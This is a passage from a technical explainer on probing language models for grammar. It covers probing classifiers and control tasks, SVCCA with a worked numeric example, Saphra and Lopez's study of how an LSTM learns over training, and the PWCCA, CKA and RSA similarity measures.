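# Unsupervised Probing of Language Models: SVCCA, Attention Weights and Structural Probes

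## What probing is and why some methods avoid a trained classifier

Probing is the study of what a language model's internal activity encodes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text from raw sentences with no grammatical annotation, so whether it develops anything like a grammatical analysis is an open question. Researchers usually look for one by training a small classifier on the numbers the network computes and checking whether the classifier can identify, say, each word's part of speech. A well-known weakness of this procedure is that the classifier may learn the grammar from its own training examples. Several other methods avoid the classifier by comparing the internal states of two models, examining the weights with which a model combines words, looking for parse trees in the distances between word vectors, or measuring how hiding one word affects another.

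### Inside BERT

Much of this work concerns BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018. BERT is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the context on both sides. Given "The dog ___ the small cat", it should assign a high probability to words like "chased".

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's representation or hidden state. Grammatical analyses describe whole words, so researchers have to merge the pieces of a split word before comparing BERT's representations with those analyses.

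Attention heads are components that mix information from other tokens into each token. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. An attention weight is the share of its attention that one token gives another in a particular head, and the weights each token gives sum to 1. For example, "small" might give 0.7 of its attention to "cat" in one head and spread the remaining 0.3 over the rest of the sentence. This pattern can look like grammar because "small" modifies "cat".

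### A sentence and its tree

Probing studies of grammar mostly use dependency grammar. A dependency tree links each word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the small cat", the root is "chased", and the tree has five links: The–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat, the–cat and small–cat. A treebank is a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with such trees.

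Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. "Dog" and "cat" are four positions apart in the sentence, but their tree distance is 2 because both link directly to "chased". "The" at the start and "small" have a tree distance of 4.

Two scores measure how well a guessed tree matches the annotated one. UAS, the unlabeled attachment score, is the percentage of words attached to the correct governing word. UUAS, the undirected version, is the percentage of annotated links that also appear in the guessed tree, ignoring their direction. The table gives both scores for two trivial guesses, one attaching every word to the next word and the other attaching every word to the previous word. It leaves the root out of the count, as researchers often do.

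| Word | Correct governor | Guess: next word | Guess: previous word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog (right) | none (wrong) |
| dog | chased | chased (right) | The (wrong) |
| chased | root, not scored | – | – |
| the | cat | small (wrong) | chased (wrong) |
| small | cat | cat (right) | the (wrong) |
| cat | chased | none (wrong) | small (wrong) |
| UAS | | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| UUAS | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

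Both guesses link the same pairs of neighbouring words, so both have a UUAS of 60%, but one has a UAS of 60% and the other a UAS of zero. More importantly, a rule that uses no grammar can score 60% here, so recovering three of these five links from BERT would not be evidence that BERT encodes grammar. Every score of this kind needs a baseline for comparison, and linking neighbouring words is the obvious one.

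### The probing classifier and its problem

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. The researcher runs sentences *x* through a trained model *f*, without changing the model, and collects the representations *f_l(x)* it produces at some layer *l*. A second, smaller model *g*, the probing classifier, then learns from labelled examples to predict a property *z*, such as part of speech, from those representations. If *g* does well on sentences held back from its training, researchers usually conclude that the representations encode *z*.

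Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. One can compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, from a probe on simpler word vectors that ignore context, or from a probe on a network with random weights. Results from the last comparison make the probe's score harder to interpret, because classifiers can decode a good deal even from random features.

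Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation preserves all the information in a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In the simplest case, the probe identifies the word "dog" from its vector and memorizes that it is a noun. The probe is then accurate because it learned parts of speech from the treebank it was trained on, even if the representation doesn't encode them.

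A probe can memorize the words in its training data. *Hidden in the Layers* (Mareček, Libovický and colleagues, 2020) reports part-of-speech probes on a translation network, scored separately on words that had and had not occurred in the probe's training data. A small neural classifier trained on the context-free word vectors of just 50 sentences reached 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. A linear classifier trained on the network's output states for 10,000 sentences scored 95.7% and 95.5%, so the problem had almost disappeared. How much a probe memorizes depends on the probe, the data and the representation, so researchers have to measure it.

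### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's measurement uses a control task, a companion to the real task with the grammar removed. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed tag, chosen at random from the 45 in the tagset. If "dog" got "adverb", that was the right answer for "dog" in every sentence. For dependency links, they randomly gave each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "small" got the "first" rule, the probe had to attach it to "The" in the example sentence and to whatever word came first in any other. A probe can get these answers right only by memorizing each word's assignment.

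A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The experiments used the Penn Treebank of English and the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. Some probes were linear. For dependency links, which connect pairs of words, the equivalent was a bilinear probe. The other probes were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

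| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency links, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the neural probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but could memorize far more. On dependency links, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on English grammar. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right, so using a simpler probe reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

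Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, hardly helped the neural probes. Shrinking the hidden layer helped much more. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-layer part-of-speech probe still scored 97.2% on the real task, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). An untrained network run over ELMo's context-free word vectors nearly matched the second layer's accuracy, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang attribute the second layer's higher selectivity to word identity being harder to recover from it, so a probe that still does well there must be relying on something else.

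*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks after testing a method that gives the probing task to the model as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test had suggested the opposite. Control accuracy depends partly on the representation, and not only on the probe as the measure assumes, because each word keeps the same random label, which is easier to learn from a vector that makes the word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relies on this dependence.

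Researchers also disagree about what "encode" should mean. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020, as Belinkov recounts, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That is right if the question is whether the information is there at all. But a complex probe is a poor test of whether the model has arranged the information so that a simple operation can extract it, which is what most people mean when they ask whether a model has learned grammar.

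Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to judge a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this check to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes might have relied on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest outperformed this control.

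### Three degrees of label use

The other response is to train no classifier. Belinkov calls such methods "parameter-less", and Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls them "parameter-free". Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, also list them separately from classifier-based probing. Both names describe whether a method fits new parameters, but for the objection that a probe learns the task from its labels, it is more useful to know where a method uses labels.

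Some methods use no labels. SVCCA, for example, takes only two sets of representation vectors and scores how closely they agree up to a linear transformation. The score measures how much the representations agree but doesn't identify what information they share. To draw a conclusion about grammar, a researcher needs another source of grammatical information. The best-known use of SVCCA on language compares a language model with taggers trained on labels, so the experiment as a whole still depends on labels, even though computing the score does not.

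Other methods use labels only for scoring. Typically the researcher computes a number for every pair of words, from attention weights or from perturbed masking (which measures how much hiding one word changes the representation of another), and a standard algorithm builds the best-scoring tree from these numbers. The researcher then compares that tree with the treebank to compute a UAS or UUAS. The procedure doesn't use correct trees to build its own, so a high score cannot come from memorized annotation. It can still come from word order, which is why results are compared with the neighbour baseline. A researcher who tries all 144 heads and reports the one that best matches the treebank is also using the labels to choose the head.

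A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the structure, the method may miss it, or the model may organize sentences in a reasonable way that linguists don't use. Mareček and colleagues list "complicated evaluation" as the drawback of unsupervised methods. The drawback they give for supervised methods is that such methods can reveal only the kind of information someone has already decided to look for.

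The remaining methods, including the structural probe, use labels to fit something other than a classifier. The structural probe is a linear transformation fitted so that squared distances between word vectors match tree distances from a treebank. It is therefore supervised, although it often appears in lists of unsupervised methods, perhaps because its output is a geometry and not a set of tags. A single linear map can memorize less than a network with 1,000 hidden units, but it can still memorize some, so the question Hewitt and Liang asked about classifiers applies to it too. The confusion over whether the method is supervised matters because the method is so prominent. In *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, a survey of 160 works, López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) credit the 2019 paper that introduced it with helping to start the field.

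Parameter-free methods remove one worry about trained classifiers, but Millière points out that they are just as correlational. They can find a structure in a model's representations that plays no part in its predictions.

### How common each approach is

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in Transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. It sorts them into behavioural studies, which examine only a model's outputs; probing studies, which train a classifier on a layer; and mechanistic studies, which investigate internal dynamics. It counts 147 studies that used probing and 140 that were mechanistic, with some overlap because mechanistic studies may also train probes. The review doesn't group methods by whether they use labels, so it gives no separate figure for SVCCA, attention reading or perturbed masking. Trained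 classifiers are clearly a mainstream tool, but it is not known how far the alternatives have displaced them.

Of the 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have raised the figure. Another reason for caution is that the success rate hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, while behavioural results varied a lot. On BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair, median scores were above 85% for the various kinds of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers and several other phenomena. If probes succeed about equally often on what models do well and what they do badly, a successful probe is weak evidence that the model's grammar is good.

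The number of probing studies on BERT-like models also fell, from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that Belinkov's critique, published in a journal in 2022, contributed to the decline. If so, it was probably not the only cause, because research on syntax in Transformers overall also peaked in 2022, and researchers were turning from BERT to models that generate text. BERT and its variants still account for 58% of the results in the review, and 69% of the studies tested only English.

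## Comparing a model's representations with SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares whole layers of neural networks, allowing for linear transformations. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights can end up with much the same information but spread it differently over their neurons (the coordinates of a layer's representation), so that no two neurons match. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a neuron as the list of values it takes over a set of inputs, and a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its neurons.

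### Computing the score

SVCCA takes two tables of activations, X and Y, one for each layer being compared. Each row is an input (for a language model, one token in its context), and each column is a neuron. Both tables must cover the same inputs, but they can have different numbers of columns, so the layers can come from quite different networks. The calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract each neuron's average from its values, so that every column is centered on zero.
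2. Apply singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and sorts them by how much the data vary along them. Direction *i* holds a share sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …) of the variance, where the s's are the singular values on the diagonal of S. Keep the top directions until they hold 99% of the variance, and drop the rest. Do the same for Y. This leaves smaller tables X′ and Y′ with *p* and *q* columns.
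3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a standard statistical method. It looks for the weights *a* and *b* that make the weighted sums X′a and Y′b correlate as strongly as possible: ρ₁ = max corr(X′a, Y′b). It then looks for the next best pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has r = min(p, q) pairs. The numbers ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρᵣ are the canonical correlations.
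4. Average them: SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

For centered data, the correlation in the third step is aᵀΣ_XY b / (√(aᵀΣ_XX a) · √(bᵀΣ_YY b)), where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariances within each table and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. The score runs from 0 to 1. SVCCA fits its weights only to the other network's activations.

### A worked example

Take two models with two neurons each and run both on the same four inputs.

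| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero. The two neurons within each model are uncorrelated, so they can serve as the singular directions. Each of X's neurons accounts for half of X's variance. The squared values of Y's neurons sum to 8 and 4, so the neurons account for two thirds and one third of Y's variance. The 99% rule therefore keeps both directions in each model.

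Y's first neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of X's neurons, but it is their sum, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The remaining direction in X is the difference between its neurons, (0, 2, −2, 0), and the remaining direction in Y is its second neuron, (1, −1, −1, 1). These are uncorrelated, so the second canonical correlation is 0 and the score is 0.5.

Despite that zero, Y's second neuron depends entirely on X. It is the product of X's two neurons, so it is 1 when they have the same sign and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of X's activations can reproduce this product, so SVCCA doesn't detect the relationship.

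Dividing Y's second neuron by ten changes its values to (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Their squares sum to 0.04, which is 0.5% of Y's variance. Y's first neuron now passes the 99% threshold alone, so the second step drops the other one. Only one pair is left, with a correlation of 1, and the score rises from 0.5 to 1.

Y hasn't lost any information, since its next layer could multiply the small neuron by ten to undo the rescaling. CCA without the cut would still give 0.5, because rescaling a neuron doesn't affect its correlations. Raghu and colleagues present this insensitivity to linear transformations as a main advantage of SVCCA. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that SVCCA has this property only if the cut keeps the same directions before and after the transformation. The cut treats directions with little variance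 as unimportant, even though a network can make important use of a small signal.

X also holds information that the reduced Y lacks, despite the score of 1. X distinguishes all four inputs, while Y's first neuron is 0 for both input 2 and input 3. X's extra direction has no partner in the reduced Y, and the average leaves it out because *r* is the number of directions in the smaller representation. A small representation that is entirely contained in a larger one therefore gets a score of 1.

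Two researchers could follow the same paper and report scores of 0.5 and 1 for the same data, because the score also depends on what they divide by and how they apply the 99% rule. The example divides by the number of pairs left after the cut, as do Kornblith and colleagues and the standard definition in *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026). Raghu and colleagues divide by "the size of the smaller of the two layers", and if that means the original size, the score stays at 0.5. Their appendix also applies the 99% rule to the singular values themselves, not to their squares. Y's singular values after the shrinking are about 2.83 and 0.2, so by that rule the small neuron accounts for 6.6% of the total and survives the cut. Removing it would require shrinking it about seventyfold.

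### Why there is a cut

SVCCA drops low-variance directions because many of them are mostly noise in a trained network. If a layer has 500 neurons but encodes its useful information in a few dozen directions, averaging over all 500 correlations will make two similar layers look different.

notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the tutorial that accompanies the SVCCA code, gives an example. It compares the second hidden layers of two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with 500 neurons, over 10,000 images. For a baseline, it makes the same comparison on random numbers.

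| Calculation | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| CCA, average of the top 20 correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions kept | 0.73 | 0.04 |

SVCCA separates the trained networks from the random numbers best. However, the tutorial keeps a fixed 20 directions here, far fewer than a 99% rule would keep. The three calculations also give similarities between 0.41 and 0.96 for the same two layers. An SVCCA score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same calculation, and scores from different papers are often not comparable.

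The random numbers score above zero because CCA has many weights to adjust and finds accidental correlations. With about as many inputs as neurons, it can find high correlations in pure noise. The tutorial recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, which is easy to arrange for language models, where every token is an input. (The four inputs in the worked example would be far too few for a real study.)

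The tutorial calls the cut a heuristic and warns that small-variance directions may matter in some networks, such as those with saturating nonlinearities (functions that flatten out for large inputs). The main SVCCA study of language uses an LSTM, a recurrent network built with such functions.

### Following a layer through training

Raghu and colleagues worked mostly with networks that classify small images. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a network from different starting weights, found the directions that the copies shared most strongly, and restricted a layer to those directions. With only the top 25 directions, a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. It took far more than 25 neurons to match this when they were chosen at random or for being the most active. The accuracy test showed that the shared directions were important for the task, at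 least in these networks, which a similarity score alone couldn't have shown.

They also used SVCCA to compare each layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Layers near the input reached their final form first. This suggested that training could use less computation if the lower layers stopped being updated partway through. In their image networks, this also improved accuracy on new images. Layers settled in the same order in an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank. Google's code repository for the method, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reports the same result for language models on WikiText-2.

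The pattern has held up fairly well in Transformers. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots saved throughout training. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, earlier layers approached their final activations faster than later ones. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after an initial phase, and that the middle layers changed most.

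Comparing a layer with its own final state shows when the layer settles, but not what it has learned by then.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a language model with networks trained to predict linguistic labels. They reasoned that if a language model encodes parts of speech, its representations should resemble those of a network trained only to predict parts of speech.

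Their language model was an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the preceding words. It had an embedding layer, which gives each word a vector regardless of context, followed by two LSTM layers. They trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training text) on 227 million words of English Wikipedia, and ran it on a test corpus after each epoch.

The taggers were similar networks with one LSTM layer. They read the same kind of text but predicted the next word's label rather than the word itself. Saphra and Lopez illustrate the labels with the sentence "These cats live in that house", from an article on pets. After "These", the language model should predict "cats", the part-of-speech tagger "noun", the meaning-class tagger "entity" and the topic tagger "pets". The topic label identifies which of 100 long Wikipedia articles the word comes from.

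Saphra and Lopez trained taggers for five sets of labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these taggers and of two variants, one that labelled the word just read and one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

| Labels | Number of labels | Training text | Next word | Word just read | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | Wikipedia | 50 | 93 | 21 |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 51 | 95 | 14 |
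| Meaning class, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 55 | 91 | 22 |
| Meaning class, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 50 | 88 | 17 |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia | 36 | 37 | 5 |

The next-word taggers were right only about half the time because the preceding words don't determine what kind of word comes next. They are still the fairer comparison, since the language model's state after "These" is also used to predict the following word.

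To interpret the scores, Saphra and Lopez needed realistic upper and lower limits. They estimated the upper limit by training a second language model on the same data with the same architecture but different starting weights. The similarity between the two models rose during training to a maximum of about 0.64, so a score of 0.5 between a language model and a tagger would be high. The 0.64 figure is specific to their set-up, partly because they chose how many canonical correlations to use.

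The taggers trained on shuffled labels provided a lower baseline for similarity. They had no linguistic categories to learn, but their similarity to the language model was still above zero. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the structure of the input text shapes a network's representations even when its training targets are random. This baseline has much the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

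### Part of speech early, topic late

In the LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse parts of speech, and this similarity appeared early in training. The meaning-class taggers consistently scored lower. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilize, though it rose during training. *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (Saphra, 2021) summarizes the order as coarse part of speech first, topic last, and fine part of speech and meaning class in between. This order makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, because knowing that a noun should follow "the" helps immediately and requires only one word of context, while the topic depends on vocabulary across a long stretch of text.

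The topic result is odd, however, because the similarity stayed below the floor, meaning that the language model resembled a tagger trained on shuffled topics more than one trained on real topics. Saphra and Lopez infer that early in training the language model discards the context it would need to identify the topic, and later learns to keep more of it. Another possible explanation is that learning real topics gives a tagger unusual representations, while a tagger trained on shuffled topics keeps more generic ones. The rise in similarity is the evidence that the language model learns topics late, but the low level of similarity is harder to interpret.

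The taggers' training texts also complicate the ranking. The coarse part-of-speech tagger was trained on Wikipedia articles that were also in the language model's training data, which Saphra and Lopez acknowledge may have raised its similarity. The meaning-class taggers were trained on a different corpus, which may explain some of the gap between them and the part-of-speech tagger. When Saphra and Lopez tested the taggers trained on that corpus on similar text, the correlations were generally higher, but not by enough to change the analysis. The contrast between part of speech and topic is safer, because both taggers were trained on the same Wikipedia articles.

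The ranking was less stable when they switched to taggers that label the word just read. Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply, and the fine part-of-speech tagger became the most similar to the language model. So the language model is closest to coarse parts of speech only in what it encodes about the next word, not in what it encodes about the words it has already read.

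The embedding layers changed in the opposite direction, starting out very similar across all the tasks and growing less similar during training. Apparently some simple properties of words are useful for almost any prediction about text, and networks learn these before they specialize. The first LSTM layer also became less similar to every tagger at the start, before the similarity recovered. The two LSTM layers were an exception to the bottom-up pattern, since the first settled slightly after the second. Saphra and Lopez attribute this to their large training corpus, which gave the model plenty of data even in the early epochs.

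*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a compatible order in Transformers with a very different method. It extracted individual features from snapshots of Pythia and OLMo, another openly released model, and compared them across training. Early snapshots mainly had features for things like suffixes and irregular plurals, while later ones had more features for abstract grammatical patterns and types of noun. The paper did not examine part of speech or topic, so it supports the general movement from local to more abstract properties but not Saphra and Lopez's exact ranking.

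### The flat curves of the diagnostic classifiers

Saphra and Lopez also ran the more common experiment on the same language model, training diagnostic classifiers (another name for probing classifiers) on its layers after each epoch. The results stayed nearly flat throughout training, even though the model was getting better at predicting words and its representations were changing substantially. Saphra and Lopez concluded that diagnostic classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns. SVCCA was also much faster, taking hours instead of days, because it needs one tagger for the whole of training, while the classifier method needs a new classifier for every layer at every epoch.

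The flat curves may be accurate. By the end of the first epoch the model had already seen 227 million words, and a classifier can do well just by recognizing words, so the information the classifiers needed may have been available from the first measurement onward. SVCCA would then have detected later changes in how the model arranged that information. Saphra and Lopez are right that SVCCA is more sensitive to change. But the experiment had no independent record of when the model learned parts of speech, so it can't establish which method dates that learning correctly.

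### Interpreting a high or a low score

A high SVCCA score, relative to a suitable baseline, is good evidence that two representations share linearly related information. A series of scores can show when that sharing begins, but neither a single score nor a series identifies the shared feature. A part-of-speech tagger must also represent other things, such as which words it has just read, and the language model may resemble it because of any of these. Comparing the model with several taggers helps, because general properties of text should raise all the scores. However, the model and the part-of-speech tagger could still share an unlabelled property that is needed to predict parts of speech but not topics.

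Low similarity scores are weaker evidence than high ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared how similar representations were with how well they supported the same task. Highly similar representations supported similar accuracy, but representations with low similarity often did too. This is because similarity scores depend on everything in the two representations, while accuracy depends only on the part relevant to the task. A language model could therefore encode topic well and still score low against a topic tagger because most of its representation encodes other things.

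An SVCCA score does not show that a model uses the information its representations share with another set. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that SVCCA depends only on covariances within and between the two sets of representations after SVD truncation, so what the rest of the network does with them is not part of the calculation. Two models could have identical hidden states and a score of 1, even if one used a particular direction in its predictions and the other multiplied it by zero. Saphra and Lopez mention earlier research on translation systems in which a classifier could often read the correct tense from the system's internal states even when the translation used the wrong tense. They raise this as a problem for probing, but it applies equally to similarity scores.

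*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) argues that similarity measures can be informative about a network's function if we accept what a linear readout can extract as a reasonable, if imperfect, proxy for that function. It also cites recurrent networks that solved the same task with similar algorithms but whose representations were arranged differently.

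Saphra likewise concedes in her thesis that there is no theoretical reason for layers with the same role in two networks to be linearly similar, although in practice they often are. She adds that it was not yet known whether a language model that more closely resembles a tagger is a better language model. Without such a link, she writes, one can't be sure that similarity analysis avoids a known flaw of diagnostic classifiers, whose accuracy often doesn't track the model's own.

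Saphra expected the method to carry over easily to Transformers. One would train a Transformer to predict tags, then compare the outputs of its feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with those of a language model. Researchers still apply SVCCA to large models. *Looking Inside LLMs*, for example, uses a variant that replaces the plain average. But according to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), another score, CKA, has largely superseded SVCCA for comparing networks with different starting weights.

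## Similarity scores on Transformer models and how far to trust them

Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA on recurrent networks. By the time researchers were comparing Transformers, SVCCA had two main alternatives, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both are meant to fix weaknesses in SVCCA, some of which come from the canonical correlations. The most serious is that canonical correlations can be perfect for unrelated layers.

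### Perfect correlations between unrelated layers

A neuron's values over *n* inputs form a list of *n* numbers, and after centering, all such lists lie in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. If a layer has *n* − 1 neurons whose centered lists are linearly independent, then every centered list is a weighted sum of theirs. This includes the lists from an unrelated network, so all the canonical correlations between the two are 1.

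Some of the correlations reach 1 well before that. If two layers have *p* and *q* independent neurons and *p* + *q* is greater than *n* − 1, at least *p* + *q* − (*n* − 1) of the correlations are exactly 1. The worked example for SVCCA had four inputs and two neurons in each model, so its first canonical correlation would have been 1 whatever numbers the table contained.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured the effect using random numbers. The average canonical correlation peaked when the layers had about as many dimensions as inputs. SVCCA was largely unaffected, because they first reduced each layer to a fixed, small number of directions. With a 99% rule, the protection depends on how many directions are kept. Many comparisons of large models use one vector per sentence or problem instead of one per token, so they may have only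 a few hundred inputs for several thousand dimensions.

### PWCCA and CKA

Morcos and colleagues (2018) proposed PWCCA, which replaces SVCCA's plain average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The weight αᵢ reflects how much of the original layer the *i*-th canonical direction accounts for. In the original definition, αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the *i*-th canonical weighted sum, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the list of values for neuron *j*. Gröger and colleagues instead add up the absolute values in hᵢ, so two papers' PWCCA scores may not be comparable. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so the score can change when the layers are swapped.

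CKA, from Kornblith and colleagues (2019), fits no weights at all. In its linear form, it takes the dot product of every pair of centered input vectors within each model. This gives each model an *n* × *n* table of how similar the inputs are to one another, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A kernel version replaces the dot product with another similarity measure, such as one that counts only very close inputs.

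The table applies the scores to the earlier worked example, before and after dividing Y's second neuron by ten.

| Score | Changes to a layer that the score ignores | Original Y | Y after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, plain average | Any invertible linear transformation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform rescaling; other invertible linear transformations only if the cut keeps the same directions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
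| PWCCA, weights from X | Uniform rescaling; any invertible linear transformation of Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, weights from Y | Uniform rescaling; any invertible linear transformation of X | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform rescaling | 0.63 | 0.71 |

CKA and the second version of PWCCA have no threshold, so the shrunken neuron's influence fades gradually instead of disappearing as it does in SVCCA. Shrinking the neuron doesn't change the plain CCA score.

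*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) writes CCA and CKA in a common form that explains the difference. Let M_ia be the squared overlap between the *i*-th principal direction of one representation and the *a*-th of the other. A version of CCA that squares the correlations adds up these overlaps with equal weight. CKA multiplies each overlap by λᵢμₐ, the product of the variances along the two directions, before adding and normalizing, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the score.

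Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores could match layers across image classifiers that had the same architecture but different starting weights. A layer in one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that CKA consistently matched layers this way and SVCCA did not. This is a good reason to prefer CKA for comparing independently trained image classifiers. The case is weaker for language models, because all the scores passed when Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on Transformer encoders. The test also checks only whether a score can distinguish layers at different depths.

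### BERT and its contemporaries

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet with 3 to 24 layers. They ran the models on the development sentences of the Penn Treebank but didn't use its annotations. They measured similarity with SVCCA, PWCCA, CKA and a stricter score that matches each neuron with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other layer.

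Models with different architectures had quite similar representations according to CKA, and somewhat less similar ones according to SVCCA and PWCCA. Their individual neurons hardly matched. This supports the original argument for SVCCA, that networks can hold similar information but spread it differently over their neurons.

The training objective seemed to matter a good deal. One version of ELMo was a Transformer but kept ELMo's objective of predicting words from the left and from the right. Its layers mostly resembled those of the recurrent ELMo models, and were more similar to GPT's than to BERT's or XLNet's. Wu and colleagues report that Voita and colleagues (2019) trained Transformers with different objectives and found that changing the objective altered the representations more, as measured by PWCCA, than changing the random starting weights did.

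Wu and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the training objective from other influences, because models in the same family usually also shared training text. Training also doesn't explain all of the similarity within families, since GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights were still more similar within each family than across families.

Lower layers were more similar across architectures than higher ones, and Voita and colleagues found the same pattern across training objectives. This is probably because lower layers are closer to the input, and every model receives the same words. The bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of untrained ones, so high similarity in those layers is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

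Fine-tuning, further training on a specific task, mainly changed the upper layers. Wu and colleagues then froze the bottom layers during fine-tuning and got comparable performance in less time. This result is more convincing than the similarity scores alone because it tests a practical consequence of them. But none of these comparisons provides direct evidence about grammar.

### Comparing BERT's geometry with parse trees

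Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare a model with grammar directly. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to study patterns of brain activity. RSA computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within one representation, does the same within the other, and correlates the two lists of similarities. This is close to CKA, but RSA can use any measure of similarity on either side, so one side can be a set of parse trees.

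Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used this to compare BERT's sentence representations with constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. They measured the similarity of two trees with a tree kernel, K, which counts the fragments the trees have in common. Longer sentences have more fragments, so they normalized the count:

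K′(t₁, t₂) = K(t₁, t₂) / √(K(t₁, t₁) · K(t₂, t₂))

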